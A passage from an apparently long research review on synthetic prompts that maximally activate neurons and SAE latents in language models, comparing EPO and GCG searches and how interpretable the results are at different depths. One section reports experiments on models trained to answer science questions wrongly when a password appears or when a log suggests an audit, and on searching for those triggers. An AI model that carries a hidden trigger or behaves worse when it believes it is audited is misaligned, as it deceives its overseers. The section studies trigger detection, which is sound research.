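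Graham and colleagues found the opposite order for EPO and GCG. EPO beat GCG 92.4% of the time on their 205 latents, but they counted only prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, which excludes most of GCG's prompts. The two results are compatible because GCG reaches higher activations when any text is allowed, while EPO does so when the text has to be reasonably fluent.

All 205 latents in the benchmark came from layer 15 or later in Gemma 2 2B or layer 14 or later in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. EPO's prompts activated 95.1% of the latents more strongly than the strongest dataset examples in the same range of cross-entropy. GPT-4o, given a description of each latent and its strongest examples, wrote prompts that beat the examples only 17.3% of the time. EPO's high success rate shows that searches can work well from about the middle of a model onward, but the benchmark has no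 early layers, so it can't show whether late latents are harder to activate.

### How reliable the gradient is

GCG relies on a rough gradient-based estimate of which token swaps will raise the activation. Cardoso and colleagues tested this estimate on 50 latents chosen to cover every layer and level of difficulty. For each latent, they took the prompts produced during the two GCG runs that ended with the highest and lowest activations. They made 128 copies of these prompts, each with one token changed. Half the new tokens came from the 1,024 that the gradient ranked best at a position, and half came from the model's predictions. They then recorded which copies had a higher activation and how the gradient had ranked the new tokens in those copies.

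Among the gradient's shortlisted tokens, those near the top were only slightly more likely to improve the prompt than those hundreds of places lower. However, the best-ranked tokens accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain. The gradient estimate is therefore useful mainly because it occasionally finds a very good swap, and a search needs to test many candidates to benefit from it.

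Gradient-guided search also misses many tokens that would raise the activation. Of the tokens sampled from the model's predictions that did raise it, many ranked high by gradient, but many others, mostly punctuation and formatting, ranked near the very bottom, where a gradient-guided search would never have tried them. Model-sampled swaps can correct for this bias, so ADAPT alternates between them and gradient-guided swaps.

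This is a plausible explanation for GCG's weakness in late layers, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The linear estimate might well get worse as more layers separate the token from the unit, but Cardoso and colleagues pooled the latents from all layers, so they would need to repeat the analysis for each layer to find out.

### Hard latents and starting prompts

Their measure of difficulty is the inverse of the average activation ratio over all six GCG prompts and all iterations. Suppose the strongest dataset example for a latent has an activation of 10. If the six prompts have an average activation of 5, the difficulty is 2. If they reach 10 almost immediately and stay there, it is about 1. A latent can therefore be difficult because GCG never finds a good prompt or because it finds one late.

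The hardest latents for GCG were in the last three of the six layers, so Cardoso and colleagues sampled hard latents from layers 17, 21 and 25. They used this sample for the repeated GCG runs described earlier, whose results varied widely even from the same starting prompt. Because the sample leaves out the earlier layers, these runs show that searches on deep latents are unreliable, but not whether searches on shallow latents are more reliable.

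Cardoso and colleagues chose the two starting prompts for that test from a set of six because the model-written one had the best average result in the main benchmark and the random one had the worst. The 50 test latents came from the same benchmark, so this choice favoured a large difference. Given that, a 62% win rate for the model-written prompt is low. A good starting prompt helps, but luck in the later swaps evidently matters a lot.

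### When a search fails on a deep unit

A successful search proves that a strong prompt exists, but a failed search is only weak evidence that none does. If GCG ends with an activation ratio of 0.3 on a latent in layer 25, the low ratio probably reflects the limits of GCG more than the properties of the latent. Before concluding that a unit has no clear trigger, a researcher can restart the search from other prompts and try a gradient-free method. A strongly activating passage from the corpus is also a good starting point. If the search saves the best prompt it has seen, the result can't be worse than that passage, unlike in Bäuerle and Wexler's runs on BERT.

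Single tokens require no search, because running the model on its whole vocabulary gives the true maximum at any depth. *Language Model Features*, a personal web page, compares such maxima with the results of a gradient search on the smallest GPT-2, using entries of the residual stream rather than neurons. At blocks 4 and 8, the strongest tokens for the first four entries were "ItemTracker", "watched", "Peb" and "(@". The gradient search found none of these at either depth. It also failed at block 1, so the failure had no obvious connection with depth. However, two of the search's answers, "Cass" and "assetsadobe", are the correct ones for a larger GPT-2 on the same page, so the page may have mixed up the models.

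Some triggers are difficult to find at any depth because part of a trigger has no effect on its own. Graham and colleagues trained models to give wrong answers to science questions whenever a password appeared in the prompt, then used EPO to search for text that made the wrong answers more likely. EPO found one-token passwords in 5.1% of cases, and GCG found them in 2.5%. Neither found any passwords of two or three tokens. A similar model gave wrong answers when a system log suggested that it was under audit, and EPO couldn't find that trigger either.

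Graham and colleagues then changed the target of the second search to a linear probe, a direction inside the model that separates prompts with the audit trigger from those without it. When EPO maximised alignment with this direction, the resulting prompts caused wrong answers in nearly 100% of cases. Training the probe required examples of the trigger, so the method could not have discovered an unknown one. But the result shows that a search can succeed on an internal direction after failing on the same model's output, probably because partial progress towards the trigger changes the alignment but not the output.

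Changing several tokens at once can also help a search that is stuck. In one of Graham and colleagues' extensions of EPO, GPT-4o rewrites the current prompts every 50 iterations. In another, every 15 iterations, the program freezes the quarter of the tokens with the highest activations and a random selection of the others, and a model that fills in gaps rewrites the rest. The first extension beat ordinary EPO on 57% of latents and lost on 38%, and the second won on 60% and lost on 37%. These improvements are modest, so being limited to single-token swaps may not be the main obstacle for most latents.

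### From latents to neurons

These findings may not apply to neurons. An SAE latent is zero on most text, which leaves a search with no gradient to follow. Cardoso and colleagues compare finding the single token that triggers some latents to looking for a needle in a haystack. Pythia's neurons use a smooth function instead of ReLU and can have slightly negative activations, so their gradients rarely vanish completely, which could make them easier to search. But neurons are more often polysemantic, and a search may settle on a weak trigger for one concept when another concept would activate the neuron more strongly.

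Thompson and colleagues published one EPO run on each of six neurons at different depths, the closest thing to a comparison of neurons by layer:

| Neuron | Highest activation with any text | Highest activation with a perplexity below 100 |
|---|---|---|
| L2.N0 | 6.71 | 2.59 |
| L7.N1 | 3.41 | 0.22 |
| L12.N2 | 6.78 | 4.95 |
| L17.N3 | 3.62 | 3.03 |
| L22.N4 | 5.41 | 2.60 |
| L27.N5 | 4.59 | 3.02 |

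Neither column shows a trend with depth. But the second column of numbers has too few values to rule one out, and those in the first are all well within the range of 2.4 to 10.2 that EPO produced in sixty runs on a single neuron in layer 10. Thompson and colleagues also give no dataset examples for these six neurons, so the table does not show how close any run came to the neuron's maximum. They compared EPO with the corpus for only two neurons, the "example" neuron and neuron 1000 in layer 3, both in the first third of the model. The strongest corpus passage for neuron 1000 had an activation of 4.6, lower than EPO's best prompts.

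More recent work has not filled this gap. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* studies MLP neurons, but a language model wrote its test sentences, and no search optimised them. *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* (2026) optimises prompts, but for directions that represent a model's persona. It describes the adaptation of feature visualisation to language models as limited.

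The nearest equivalent for single neurons concerns proteins. *Automated Neuron Labelling Enables Generative Steering and Interpretability in Protein Language Models* (2025) searches for amino-acid sequences that activate a chosen neuron in two small models, with 8 million and 35 million parameters. It starts from a random sequence, hides some of the amino acids and raises the neuron's activation while the model fills them in. It repeats this for a fixed number of steps and keeps the sequence with the highest activation. The method needs no gradients, but relies on the layers after the neuron to turn the raised activation into a suitable sequence. A neuron in the last layer has no later layers, so depth could affect this search differently from one that swaps tokens.

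## What have the prompts shown in early layers and in later ones?

Thompson and colleagues published synthetic prompts for eight neurons in Pythia-12B, in layers 2, 3, 7, 10, 12, 17, 22 and 27. These prompts are almost all the direct evidence on whether such prompts explain neurons better in some layers than in others. The model has 20,480 neurons in each of 36 layers, so the eight are about one neuron in 92,000. Hugging Face's *pythia-12b-deduped / config.json*, the settings file for a twin model trained on deduplicated text, confirms the number of layers and neurons per layer.

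The prompts seem to explain less in early layers, but this could easily be chance, since there are only eight neurons and most had only one run. The "example" neuron in layer 10 has a clear description at high activations, while the neuron in layer 3 has none. Among the other six, the two in the earliest layers had the weakest readable prompts relative to their strongest prompts.

### A layer 3 neuron without a clear description

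Neuron 1000 in layer 3 responds mostly to the last few tokens of a prompt, which Thompson and colleagues call a common feature of neurons in early layers. They show token attributions for six of its EPO prompts and suggest three things that activate it:

- It may respond to words for parts of a system, such as "nodal", "modules", "element" and "subsystem".
- It responds strongly to list markers such as "1:" and "2:".
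- The word "depending" causes a strong reaction.

A neuron that depends on the last few tokens is unlikely to be detecting technical manuals, even though "modules", "1:" and "depending" might all appear in one. A simple test would be to end neutral sentences with each of these and see whether each ending raises the activation by itself.

The "example" neuron also responds to unrelated text, but mainly at activations below 5. For the layer 3 neuron, even the prompts that activate it most strongly are mixed. Thompson and colleagues conclude that its behaviour is not easy to decipher and that the prompts give only a little evidence about its function.

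EPO's best prompts activated the neuron more strongly than the strongest corpus passage, which reached 4.6, but they did not make the neuron any easier to understand. In *fluent dreaming for language models ai interpretability*, the post that introduced the paper, Thompson and colleagues warn that polysemantic neurons make both synthetic prompts and dataset examples hard to interpret.

More searching might have found a clearer pattern for the layer 3 neuron. Thompson and colleagues report sixty runs for the layer 10 neuron but do not say how many they did for the layer 3 neuron. If some prompt activates the layer 3 neuron much more strongly than any EPO found, the published prompts may be like the mixed prompts that gave the layer 10 neuron activations below 5.

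### Six neurons from layers 2 to 27

Thompson and colleagues also ran EPO once on each of six other neurons to give what they call "an unbiased perspective". The neurons' layer and index numbers follow a regular pattern, from neuron 0 in layer 2 and neuron 1 in layer 7 up to neuron 5 in layer 27, so the researchers probably didn't choose them based on the prompts EPO found. For each neuron, the table shows the most activating prompt with a perplexity below 100 and the most activating prompt at any perplexity.

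| Neuron | Strongest prompt with a perplexity below 100 | Strongest prompt |
|---|---|---|
| L2.N0 | HRC) and other discoursing agencies. In Chap | OPLE COURT) st AdditionalAttoursshinelicense CopyrightSent |
| L7.N1 | ”). The reason why Dadaab was created, and the | ”’ The reason why Horus actually was awaited-’ what |
| L12.N2 | HELSTON… but has not escaped entirely un | WEabINGTON ration per-It hardware not escaped entirely un |
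| L17.N3 | Theater® is the interactive hit on TV, streaming online or | UCLA work, The CW incarnative ABC form currently 24 USA |
| L22.N4 | BURG Code and SA 2000-01:9, a | Iz VII Code and SA 2000-179:14 limited a |
| L27.N5 | wont get it. I think Jace is the surprise m | selection poker is. ALL predict JLO being the first m |

The layer 12 neuron is the easiest to interpret. All seven prompts on its frontier contain "not", "escaped" and "entirely" and end in "un", as if the next word were "unscathed". The search kept these words while replacing the beginning of the prompt with nonsense, which suggests that they raise the activation and aren't shared only because the prompts descend from the same earlier one. The prompts don't show which part of the phrase matters. The neuron might respond to "un" after "escaped", or after any negation, as in "not entirely unexpected". Testing sentences with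 only one of these features would help to decide.

The prompts for the layer 17 neuron share the subject of television. The strongest prompt is gibberish, but it contains the names of three American networks, The CW, ABC and USA. It shares almost no words with the readable prompt, so their common subject is better evidence than a phrase repeated in several variants would be. But mentioning television is not enough for a strong activation, since "STV is the best format on TV, the radio and" reaches only 0.13, while "OPLE TODAY is the newest hit on TV, streaming online and" reaches 2.10. A better guess might be that the neuron responds to places where people can watch a programme.

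The prompts for the layer 27 neuron seem to be about predicting a winner, but one pair suggests that the last token matters too. A prompt ending in "I think Jace is the best." has an activation of −0.11, and replacing the full stop with "m" raises it to 2.27. The "m" may be the start of a longer word, but the prompt doesn't show which one. Describing the neuron as responding to predictions would not explain this increase.

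The layer 22 prompts look like references to a legal code. All four contain "Code and SA" and end in "a". The three strongest have "limited" just before the "a" and produce activations of 4.84 or higher, compared with 2.60 for the one without it. The numbers in the references also differ between prompts, so the effect of "limited" is uncertain. Since the four prompts are variants of one line, the legal reference may be left over from an early stage of the search and have little effect on the neuron's activation.

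The layer 7 neuron's activation depends on how a prompt is phrased, although its prompts might suggest that it responds to explanations of why something began. The prompt about why Dadaab, a town in Kenya, "was created, and the" has an activation of 0.22, while a version ending in "was created initially — the" reaches 1.98. The subject is the same, so the difference must come from the changes in wording and punctuation.

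The layer 2 neuron's activation depends on how the prompt ends. "HRC) and other discoursing members held a meeting" has an activation of −0.05, while a prompt with the same opening that ends in "organizations. In Chap" reaches 2.54. Prompts that activate the neuron more strongly end in "organizationsPosted In", an opening footnote marker or "CopyrightSent". These endings might all mark a break between ordinary text and something else, such as a heading or a copyright notice, but without more prompts this is a guess.

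The prompts for layers 12 and 17 are therefore the most informative, and those for layer 2 the least. Token attributions also show that the layer 2 neuron responds to tokens near the end of the prompt, whereas the layer 12 neuron and especially the layer 17 neuron respond to earlier context. This agrees with *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), a survey that associates early layers with short sequences of tokens and middle layers with more abstract concepts.

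These readings are subjective, and someone who expects early neurons to be obscure may give up on their prompts sooner. A fairer test would have readers describe each neuron from its prompts without knowing its layer, then score their descriptions on new sentences.

### How much activation readable prompts keep

A less subjective measure is the share of a neuron's highest activation that a readable prompt reaches. For the layer 2 neuron, the best prompt with a perplexity below 100 reaches 2.59 and the best prompt overall reaches 6.71, so the share is 39%. The next table gives this share for all six neurons at that limit and at two looser ones, 121 and 403. A perplexity of 121 is one standard deviation above the average for short pieces of text, and 403 is roughly the edge of what Thompson and colleagues treat as normal.

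| Neuron | Perplexity below 100 | Below 121 | Below 403 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2.N0 | 39% | 39% | 59% |
| L7.N1 | 6% | 58% | 74% |
| L12.N2 | 73% | 75% | 75% |
| L17.N3 | 84% | 84% | 88% |
| L22.N4 | 48% | 48% | 89% |
| L27.N5 | 66% | 72% | 72% |

With a limit of 100, the two earliest neurons have the lowest shares. Even if depth made no difference, this would happen by chance one time in fifteen.

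The result also depends heavily on the perplexity limit, and no limit makes the share rise steadily with depth. The layer 7 neuron has a prompt with an activation of 1.98 and a perplexity of 111.59, so raising the limit from 100 to 121 increases its share from 6% to 58% and puts it above the layer 22 neuron. With a limit of 403, the layer 2 neuron still has the lowest share, but the deepest neuron, in layer 27, has the next lowest.

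Another weakness of the shares is that they are measured from an activation of zero, which is a natural starting point only after Pythia's activation function, GELU, has been applied. An activation of zero then means that the neuron adds nothing to the residual stream. Thompson and colleagues do not say whether they recorded activations before or after GELU. The lowest activation in their results for these neurons, −0.11, is possible in either case, since GELU's output can be as low as about −0.17.

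Suppose the recorded values came from before GELU and a typical value on ordinary text was −2. Measured from that level, the layer 7 neuron's best readable prompt would reach 2.22 out of 5.41, or 41% instead of 6%. The share for layer 2 would rise from 39% to 53%. The six neurons would keep the same order, but the layer 7 result would be much less striking.

The strongest prompts also differ in how garbled they are. The strongest layer 2 prompt has a perplexity of about 157,000, a hundred times that of the strongest layer 27 prompt. Leaving out prompts with a perplexity above 3,000 would raise the layer 2 share to 44%, so garbling accounts for only a small part of the difference in shares.

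### Prompts for a known output

Thompson and colleagues also searched for prompts that make the model predict a particular next token. The model computes these predictions after the last layer, so they are not neurons, but their meaning is known in advance. We can therefore use them to check what a reader can learn from a prompt.

The search maximised the target token's score minus the score of the most likely alternative. A positive difference means that the target is the model's most likely next token. EPO ran twice for each of the tokens "dog", "AI" and "grand". The program rejected prompts containing a variation of the target, because otherwise the search often just repeated the target.

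One prompt for "dog" was "canine not running is shown by 1. >The", with a difference of 3.24. A reader could guess the target from "canine". One prompt for "grand" was "Retail Center, Tradewinds Kona, speaks during its", with a difference of 3.48. The model was probably about to write "grand opening", but a reader who did not know the target would more likely guess something about shops. A prompt for "AI" ended in "It's data, everything an", which suggests computing but not "AI" specifically.

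A search can therefore succeed on a deep target and still leave its meaning unclear. The readable prompts were also much weaker than the best ones. For "dog", the highest difference was 1.13 below a perplexity of 100, compared with 4.62 for text of any perplexity. For "AI" and "grand", the highest differences below 100 were −1.22 and −0.88, so none of the readable prompts made either word the model's top prediction. The corresponding shares would be negative, which makes the share a poor measure for targets like these.

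### Why eight neurons cannot settle the question

The shares also varied widely across the layer 10 neuron's sixty runs, from 0% in the worst run to at least 84% in the best, with a perplexity limit of about 148. Repeated runs on this one neuron differed as much as the single runs on six neurons in different layers.

The neurons in layers 2, 3, 7 and 10 are all in the first third of the model, so it is also misleading to treat the layer 10 neuron as the late-layer counterpart of the layer 3 neuron. Those in layers 12, 17 and 22 are in the middle third, and only the one in layer 27 is in the last third. None is in the last eight layers, where neurons might differ most from those in early layers.

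Thompson and colleagues don't explain why they used the layer 10 neuron for so many runs. They may have chosen it because its prompts were unusually clear. If one neuron in ten had clear prompts, a researcher who tried twenty would have an 88% chance of finding at least one, regardless of the layer. The six-neuron experiment largely avoids this problem, but it includes only one neuron per layer, so a difference between two layers could just be a difference between two neurons.

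Research on other units does not fill the gap. In BERT, Baeumel and colleagues found that unconstrained vectors produced lower activations in higher layers, but their units were MLP outputs rather than hidden neurons. They also list the words nearest to the vectors for three units in layer 1 and three in layer 12. In five of the six lists, the words look unrelated. The other list, for a layer 12 unit, includes "contradictory" and "conflicting", but their similarities to the vector are only 0.19 and 0.16, and the name of a beetle family ranks between them.

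Cardoso and colleagues asked three people to rate how well synthetic prompts revealed what SAE latents respond to. Fifty of the 60 latents came from layers 17, 21 and 25 of Gemma 2 2B, so we can't tell from the ratings whether prompts for early or late layers are easier to interpret. Graham and colleagues consider latents more precise targets than neurons, which may be one reason researchers have done so little to follow up the work on neurons.

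EPO can find prompts with a recognisable common element in layers 10, 12 and 17, and prompts with no clear explanation in layer 3. This is consistent with early neurons being harder to explain, but the same results would not be surprising if depth made no difference. Even if readers could explain only half the neurons in every layer, they would be able to explain all four of the neurons from layer 12 onwards about 6% of the time.

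A proper comparison would not need many more neurons. Suppose readers could explain 60% of late neurons from their prompts but only 30% of early ones. A study with about 42 neurons from each group would have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. Running EPO three times on each neuron would take about 14 hours in total on the graphics card that Thompson and colleagues used.

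## Why might a neuron's depth affect how much its prompts explain?

Thompson and colleagues' eight neurons are too few to show whether depth matters. Other researchers have examined far more neurons by collecting dataset examples or analysing weights instead of using synthetic inputs, and their work suggests three ways depth could matter. Early neurons may each respond to many unrelated token patterns, so the strongest prompt shows only one of them. Middle neurons may respond to the topic or style of a passage, which a short phrase can show. Late neurons may be easier to describe by the tokens they make more likely than by the text that activates them. Much of the evidence comes from older models, and studies from 2025 and 2026 only partly support it.

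### Token patterns in early layers

A model's early layers reassemble many words and names that the tokeniser has split. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage et al., 2022) describes neurons that do this. Each one activates on the last piece of a word only if the right pieces come before it.

There are far more names, set phrases and words split into several tokens than there are neurons in a layer. Suppose a model has to recognise 200,000 of them in one layer of 20,480 neurons, the width of a layer in Pythia-12B, and uses five neurons for each. Every neuron would then help recognise about 49. A list of all 49 would describe the neuron well, even if they had no common theme. A search for the strongest input would return only one of them, either the one with the highest activation or another if the search got stuck.

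A prompt also cannot easily show several of these patterns at once. A first-layer neuron depends largely on the token at its own position. If it responds to the final pieces of two different words, no prompt can put both pieces in the same position. The "example" neuron in layer 10 could respond to stacked phrases because nine layers of attention had already gathered information from several positions.

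In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Wes Gurnee and colleagues found polysemantic neurons in early layers and neurons that each track one context in middle layers, which fits this account. They studied seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained classifiers to detect features of a text, such as its language, from the activations of a few neurons at a time. This is the most relevant of the older studies because Thompson and colleagues' model is also from the Pythia family.

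In *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023), Elena Voita and colleagues found a different pattern in Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Many neurons in the early layers detected particular tokens or short sequences of tokens. If a neuron detects a single token, its strongest prompt should be among the easiest to interpret, since changing anything else in the prompt would have little effect on its activation. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of neurons never activated on a large and varied collection of text. OPT uses ReLU, so a search for prompts that activate one of these neurons would have no gradient to follow.

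Neurons with several triggers also occur well beyond the early layers. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* sampled 100 neurons from each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B-it (4 and 18) and two in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (18 and 22), and split their input weights into components. Removing one component pushed a neuron's activation towards zero on the passages matching that component, but hardly changed it on other passages that strongly activated the neuron. The neurons therefore had separate triggers that could be switched off individually.

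In Gemma, these components described early neurons about as well as later ones. The researchers gave a language model one of the passages that most strongly activated a neuron, along with five descriptions, one of which belonged to the matching component. The model picked the right description 55% of the time for layer 4 and 60% for layer 18. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. In another test, 46% of component descriptions in layer 4 and 47% in layer 18 correctly predicted which new sentences would activate the neuron more.

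Within Gemma, the paper's method led the better SAE method by 12 points in layer 4 and 10 points in layer 18, so there is no sign that early neurons are harder to separate. The paper suggests they may be, because the method's lead over SAEs was smaller in layer 4 of Gemma than in layer 18 of Llama, but that comparison mixes two models.

### Topics and contexts in middle layers

The 2020 study by Geva and colleagues is the usual source for the idea that neurons become more abstract with depth. Students looked for patterns in the passages that activated each neuron most strongly, and classified each pattern as shallow if the passages shared words or semantic if they shared a subject. Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9 of the 16-layer model, and semantic patterns were more common in layers 10 to 16. Geva and colleagues also deleted the last token of each passage, which changed the activation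 most in the lower layers. This is what one would expect if lower neurons depend on the latest word and higher neurons depend on the whole passage.

A twelve-token prompt can show a topic well because attention takes weighted averages. Suppose an attention head gives equal weight to every token so far, and a neuron's activation rises with the share of those tokens that concern television. On a typical web page about television, perhaps 10 tokens in 100 do, a share of 0.1. A search could find a prompt in which six of the twelve tokens do, a share of 0.5. The prompt exaggerates the topic, which makes it easier to recognise. This averaging may be why the prompts for the layer 17 neuron in Pythia-12B contained so many names of television networks.

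The advantage depends on the neuron responding to an average. A short prompt may not be able to activate a neuron that responds to the closing bracket of a long function, or to a character's name when it reappears after several pages.

Context can also matter from a model's first layer. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) studied the first attention layer of GPT-2 Small, approximating each head's attention as a fixed preference for certain positions plus adjustments that depend on the tokens. Some heads spread their attention broadly over earlier positions and depended little on which tokens were there, so their output is roughly an average of the preceding text. The paper used these heads to find context-sensitive neurons. A model can thus start to track a passage's subject after one round of attention, so a first-layer neuron might respond mainly to a topic.

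The depth at which neurons follow longer stretches of text also varies between model families. *Hierarchical Frequency Tagging Probe (HFTP)* (2025) gave six models text in which phrases or sentences recur at a regular rate, and looked for MLP neurons whose activation repeats at the same rate. Most of these neurons were in the middle layers of a GPT model, but in the early layers of Gemma. In the layer where they were most common, they made up 27% of neurons in Gemma, 22% in Gemma 2, 11% in Llama 2 and 4.5% in Llama 3.1. A neuron that follows sentences in this way doesn't necessarily respond to a particular topic, but the differences make it risky to assume that middle layers have the same function in different models.

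Even within one architecture, training can change what early neurons respond to. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared ordinary models, which write from left to right, with versions retrained to fill in hidden tokens. In the early layers of an ordinary LLaMA model, 2,821 neurons were strongly active on adjectives and other modifiers when the task was to identify which person a sentence refers to. During an arithmetic puzzle, more than 1,000 responded to numerical or technical content. The two tasks contain different words, so we can't tell from these counts whether any neuron responded to both kinds of content. In the converted models, a typical category had only about 50 to 200 early neurons on either task, and these responded to broad cues about genre.

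### Neurons that favour a next token

Some late neurons mainly raise the scores of particular next tokens. Elhage and colleagues described late neurons that reverse what early neurons do, helping the model write a word out as a series of tokens. *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2* discusses a neuron that raises the score of "an" and of versions of the word that are capitalized or have no space before them.

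The texts that activate such a neuron may have nothing visible in common. "She peeled", "We waited half" and "It was such" could all come before "an", but they share no words and no subject. Several attention heads can each detect one kind of context and activate the same neuron. A synthetic prompt might end in any of these phrases, just before the word that would explain why it activates the neuron. Running the model on the finished prompt and listing the most likely next tokens would supply the missing word with very little compute. The layer 12 neuron whose prompts break off at "un" would be a good candidate for this check.

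*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) measures how much descriptions based on a unit's output differ from those based on its input. The tests covered SAE latents in several models and 80 neurons from each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For the input-based description, a language model summarised the passages that activated a unit most strongly. For the main output-based description, it summarised the 50 tokens with the highest scores under the unit's output weights and the 50 with the lowest.

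Each description then went through two tests:

- **Input test.** A second language model wrote five sentences that should activate the unit according to the description, and five neutral ones. The description passed if the first group had the higher average activation.
- **Output test.** The researchers raised the unit's activation artificially while the model continued three short openings such as "I think". They did the same with two randomly chosen units, then asked a language model which of the three sets of texts fitted the description. Guessing would succeed a third of the time.

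On the input test, descriptions based on passages that strongly activate the neuron passed for 85.6% of the Llama neurons, and those based on output weights passed for 71.2%. An unrelated description would pass about half the time by chance, so this test is easy to pass. On the output test, the output-weight descriptions did better. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also report that these descriptions gradually improved on the output test with depth. This agrees with the earlier finding by Geva and colleagues that output weights begin to match the actual next token only from layer 11 of 16.

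*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) helps explain the trend. It converted the residual stream into a prediction after each layer and found that the ten most frequent tokens in the language dominated the early predictions. These tokens make up about a quarter of ordinary text, so they are a sensible guess when the model has gathered little context. The result concerns the whole residual stream, not single neurons, but it shows that next-token scores are a poor guide to what early layers compute.

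*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* uses kurtosis to measure how far a few tokens stand out from the rest in the scores given by a neuron's output weights. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the standardised scores, minus 3, so a normal distribution has a value of 0. If 50,000 tokens had normally distributed scores except for twenty that were ten standard deviations above average, the kurtosis would be about 3.5. In a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the median neuron's kurtosis was near zero before training and rose sharply early in training. After training, it was highest around layers 15 to 20 and in the final layers, and several other model families had a similar pattern. Neurons with a few clearly favoured tokens are therefore common in the middle of a model as well as at the end.

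SAE latents seem to change in a similar way. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) counted the latents in Gemma 3 4B that were active in connection with nouns the model was about to produce. Up to layers 15 to 17, the latents seemed mostly to encode the current and previous tokens. The count then rose from about 1,500 at layer 17 to 3,500 at layer 24 and stayed there. That count includes latents that were active for only one noun, perhaps by chance. A stricter count of latents with at least five activations from a single category of noun rose only slightly after layer 15 and jumped in the last layer, so the evidence for a change around the middle of the model depends on the counting method.

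On the output test, even the best descriptions of MLP units succeeded only 45% to 50% of the time, compared with about 66% for latents in the residual stream. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that each MLP layer changes the residual stream only gradually, so amplifying one of its units has less effect. The success rates are averages over all layers. Descriptions of late neurons' output may do better, as they should if those neurons mostly help predict the next token.

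A description may need to cover both a unit's input and its output. In one example, a unit activates on sentences about competition in business and finance, and its output favours words about war, which suggests phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". A synthetic prompt could reveal the business context but would give a reader no reason to think of war. When the researchers compared input and output descriptions for 100 latents from Gemma 2 2B, they judged 41% of the pairs similar and 13% unrelated. In another 23%, the two described different aspects that made sense together, and in the remaining 23%, the output description was a more general version of the input one. These figures exclude pairs with weak descriptions, because all 100 latents had descriptions that passed both tests.

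Output weights can also help find activating inputs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 Gemma 2 2B latents that had no known activating text and built prompts from their output descriptions and the tokens they favoured or disfavoured. The prompts activated 62% of those in the residual stream but only 9.1% of those in the MLP layers. In 73% of the successful cases, a single token after the start-of-text marker was enough. A search for a late neuron's strongest input could start from a prompt containing tokens the neuron favours or disfavours, but the low rate for MLP latents suggests this would often fail.

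### How well descriptions fit neurons at each depth

Four projects have found that descriptions built from dataset examples are not worst in early layers, at least over the first part of the model. One would expect them to be worst there if early neurons respond to a mix of unrelated patterns.

Alex Foote and colleagues (*Neuron to Graph*, 2023) turned the passages that most strongly activate each neuron into a graph of the activating tokens and the context those tokens need, then checked how well the graph predicted activations on other text. Another of the four projects is OpenAI's scoring of GPT-4's neuron descriptions (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, 2023). SASC, summarised in Atkinson and Feucht's class notes (*Automated Interpretability*, 2024), finds the short word sequences that activate a unit most and has a language model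 summarise them. Its test on BERT used factors, an earlier relative of SAE latents.

In the largest project, *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) from the research organisation Transluce described every MLP neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each neuron, they generated 25 candidate descriptions from the passages that activated it most strongly and kept the one from which a second model could best predict the neuron's activations. A description's score is the correlation between predicted and real activations.

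| Project | Model and units | How scores changed with depth |
|---|---|---|
| Foote and colleagues | Six-layer model, neurons | Best in early layers, worse later |
| Bills and colleagues | GPT-2 XL, 307,200 neurons | Fell |
| SASC | BERT, factors | Fell in later layers |
| Choi and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 458,752 neurons | Fell from layer 1 to layer 11, then rose |

Descriptions score well in early layers partly because neurons there depend heavily on the current token. Bills and colleagues compared their descriptions with a lookup table that stores a neuron's average activation for each token. If a neuron depended only on the current token, the table would predict its activation perfectly, and a description that named the right tokens would do almost as well. Both are less accurate when the neuron also depends on context.

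A description that names a token and ignores its context can also score well. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, points out that a scorer can mark the word "stop" as activating wherever it appears and still get a high correlation, even if the neuron responds to "stop" only in some contexts. Missed activations lower the correlation more than false alarms do.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons more strictly. It checked whether a neuron activated on all the texts that mention the described concept and on no others, and whether changing the neuron's activation altered how the model handled that concept. Even the descriptions GPT-4 was most confident about had high error rates and little causal effect. So the decline in GPT-2 scores with depth is a trend among descriptions that were mostly poor. In layer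 10, Atkinson and Feucht report an average score of only 0.147.

The Llama results are more informative because the descriptions were much better. On 100 random neurons, they scored 0.61 on average, against 0.55 for descriptions by a human expert. Scores fell and then rose with depth whichever of three language models wrote the descriptions, so the choice of model probably does not explain the pattern. It could still be specific to Llama, since the GPT-2 scores did not recover in later layers. In announcing the GPT-2 work, OpenAI said the method did worse on larger models, possibly because later layers are harder to explain. The rise in Llama after layer 11 of 32 is evidence against that as a general rule.

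In some Llama layers, notably 14 to 18 and 30 to 31, the scores formed two groups, one for well-explained neurons and one for poorly explained neurons, so the layer's average describes few of its neurons. The low point at layer 11 is about a third of the way through Llama, close to the relative depth of the "example" neuron and the layer 12 neuron in Pythia-12B, whose prompts were among the clearest. Both results can hold because the models differ and a hard layer can contain easy neurons. A layer's average difficulty is therefore a poor guide to what a researcher will find in one of its neurons.

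### Many examples and one maximum

Early neurons can have accurate descriptions and still yield obscure synthetic prompts, because the two methods use different amounts of information. Suppose a neuron has four unrelated triggers. Its activation is 8 on "copper", 7 on "Thursday", 6 on "ended", 6 on "://" and 0 on everything else. A 100-token test text contains each trigger once.

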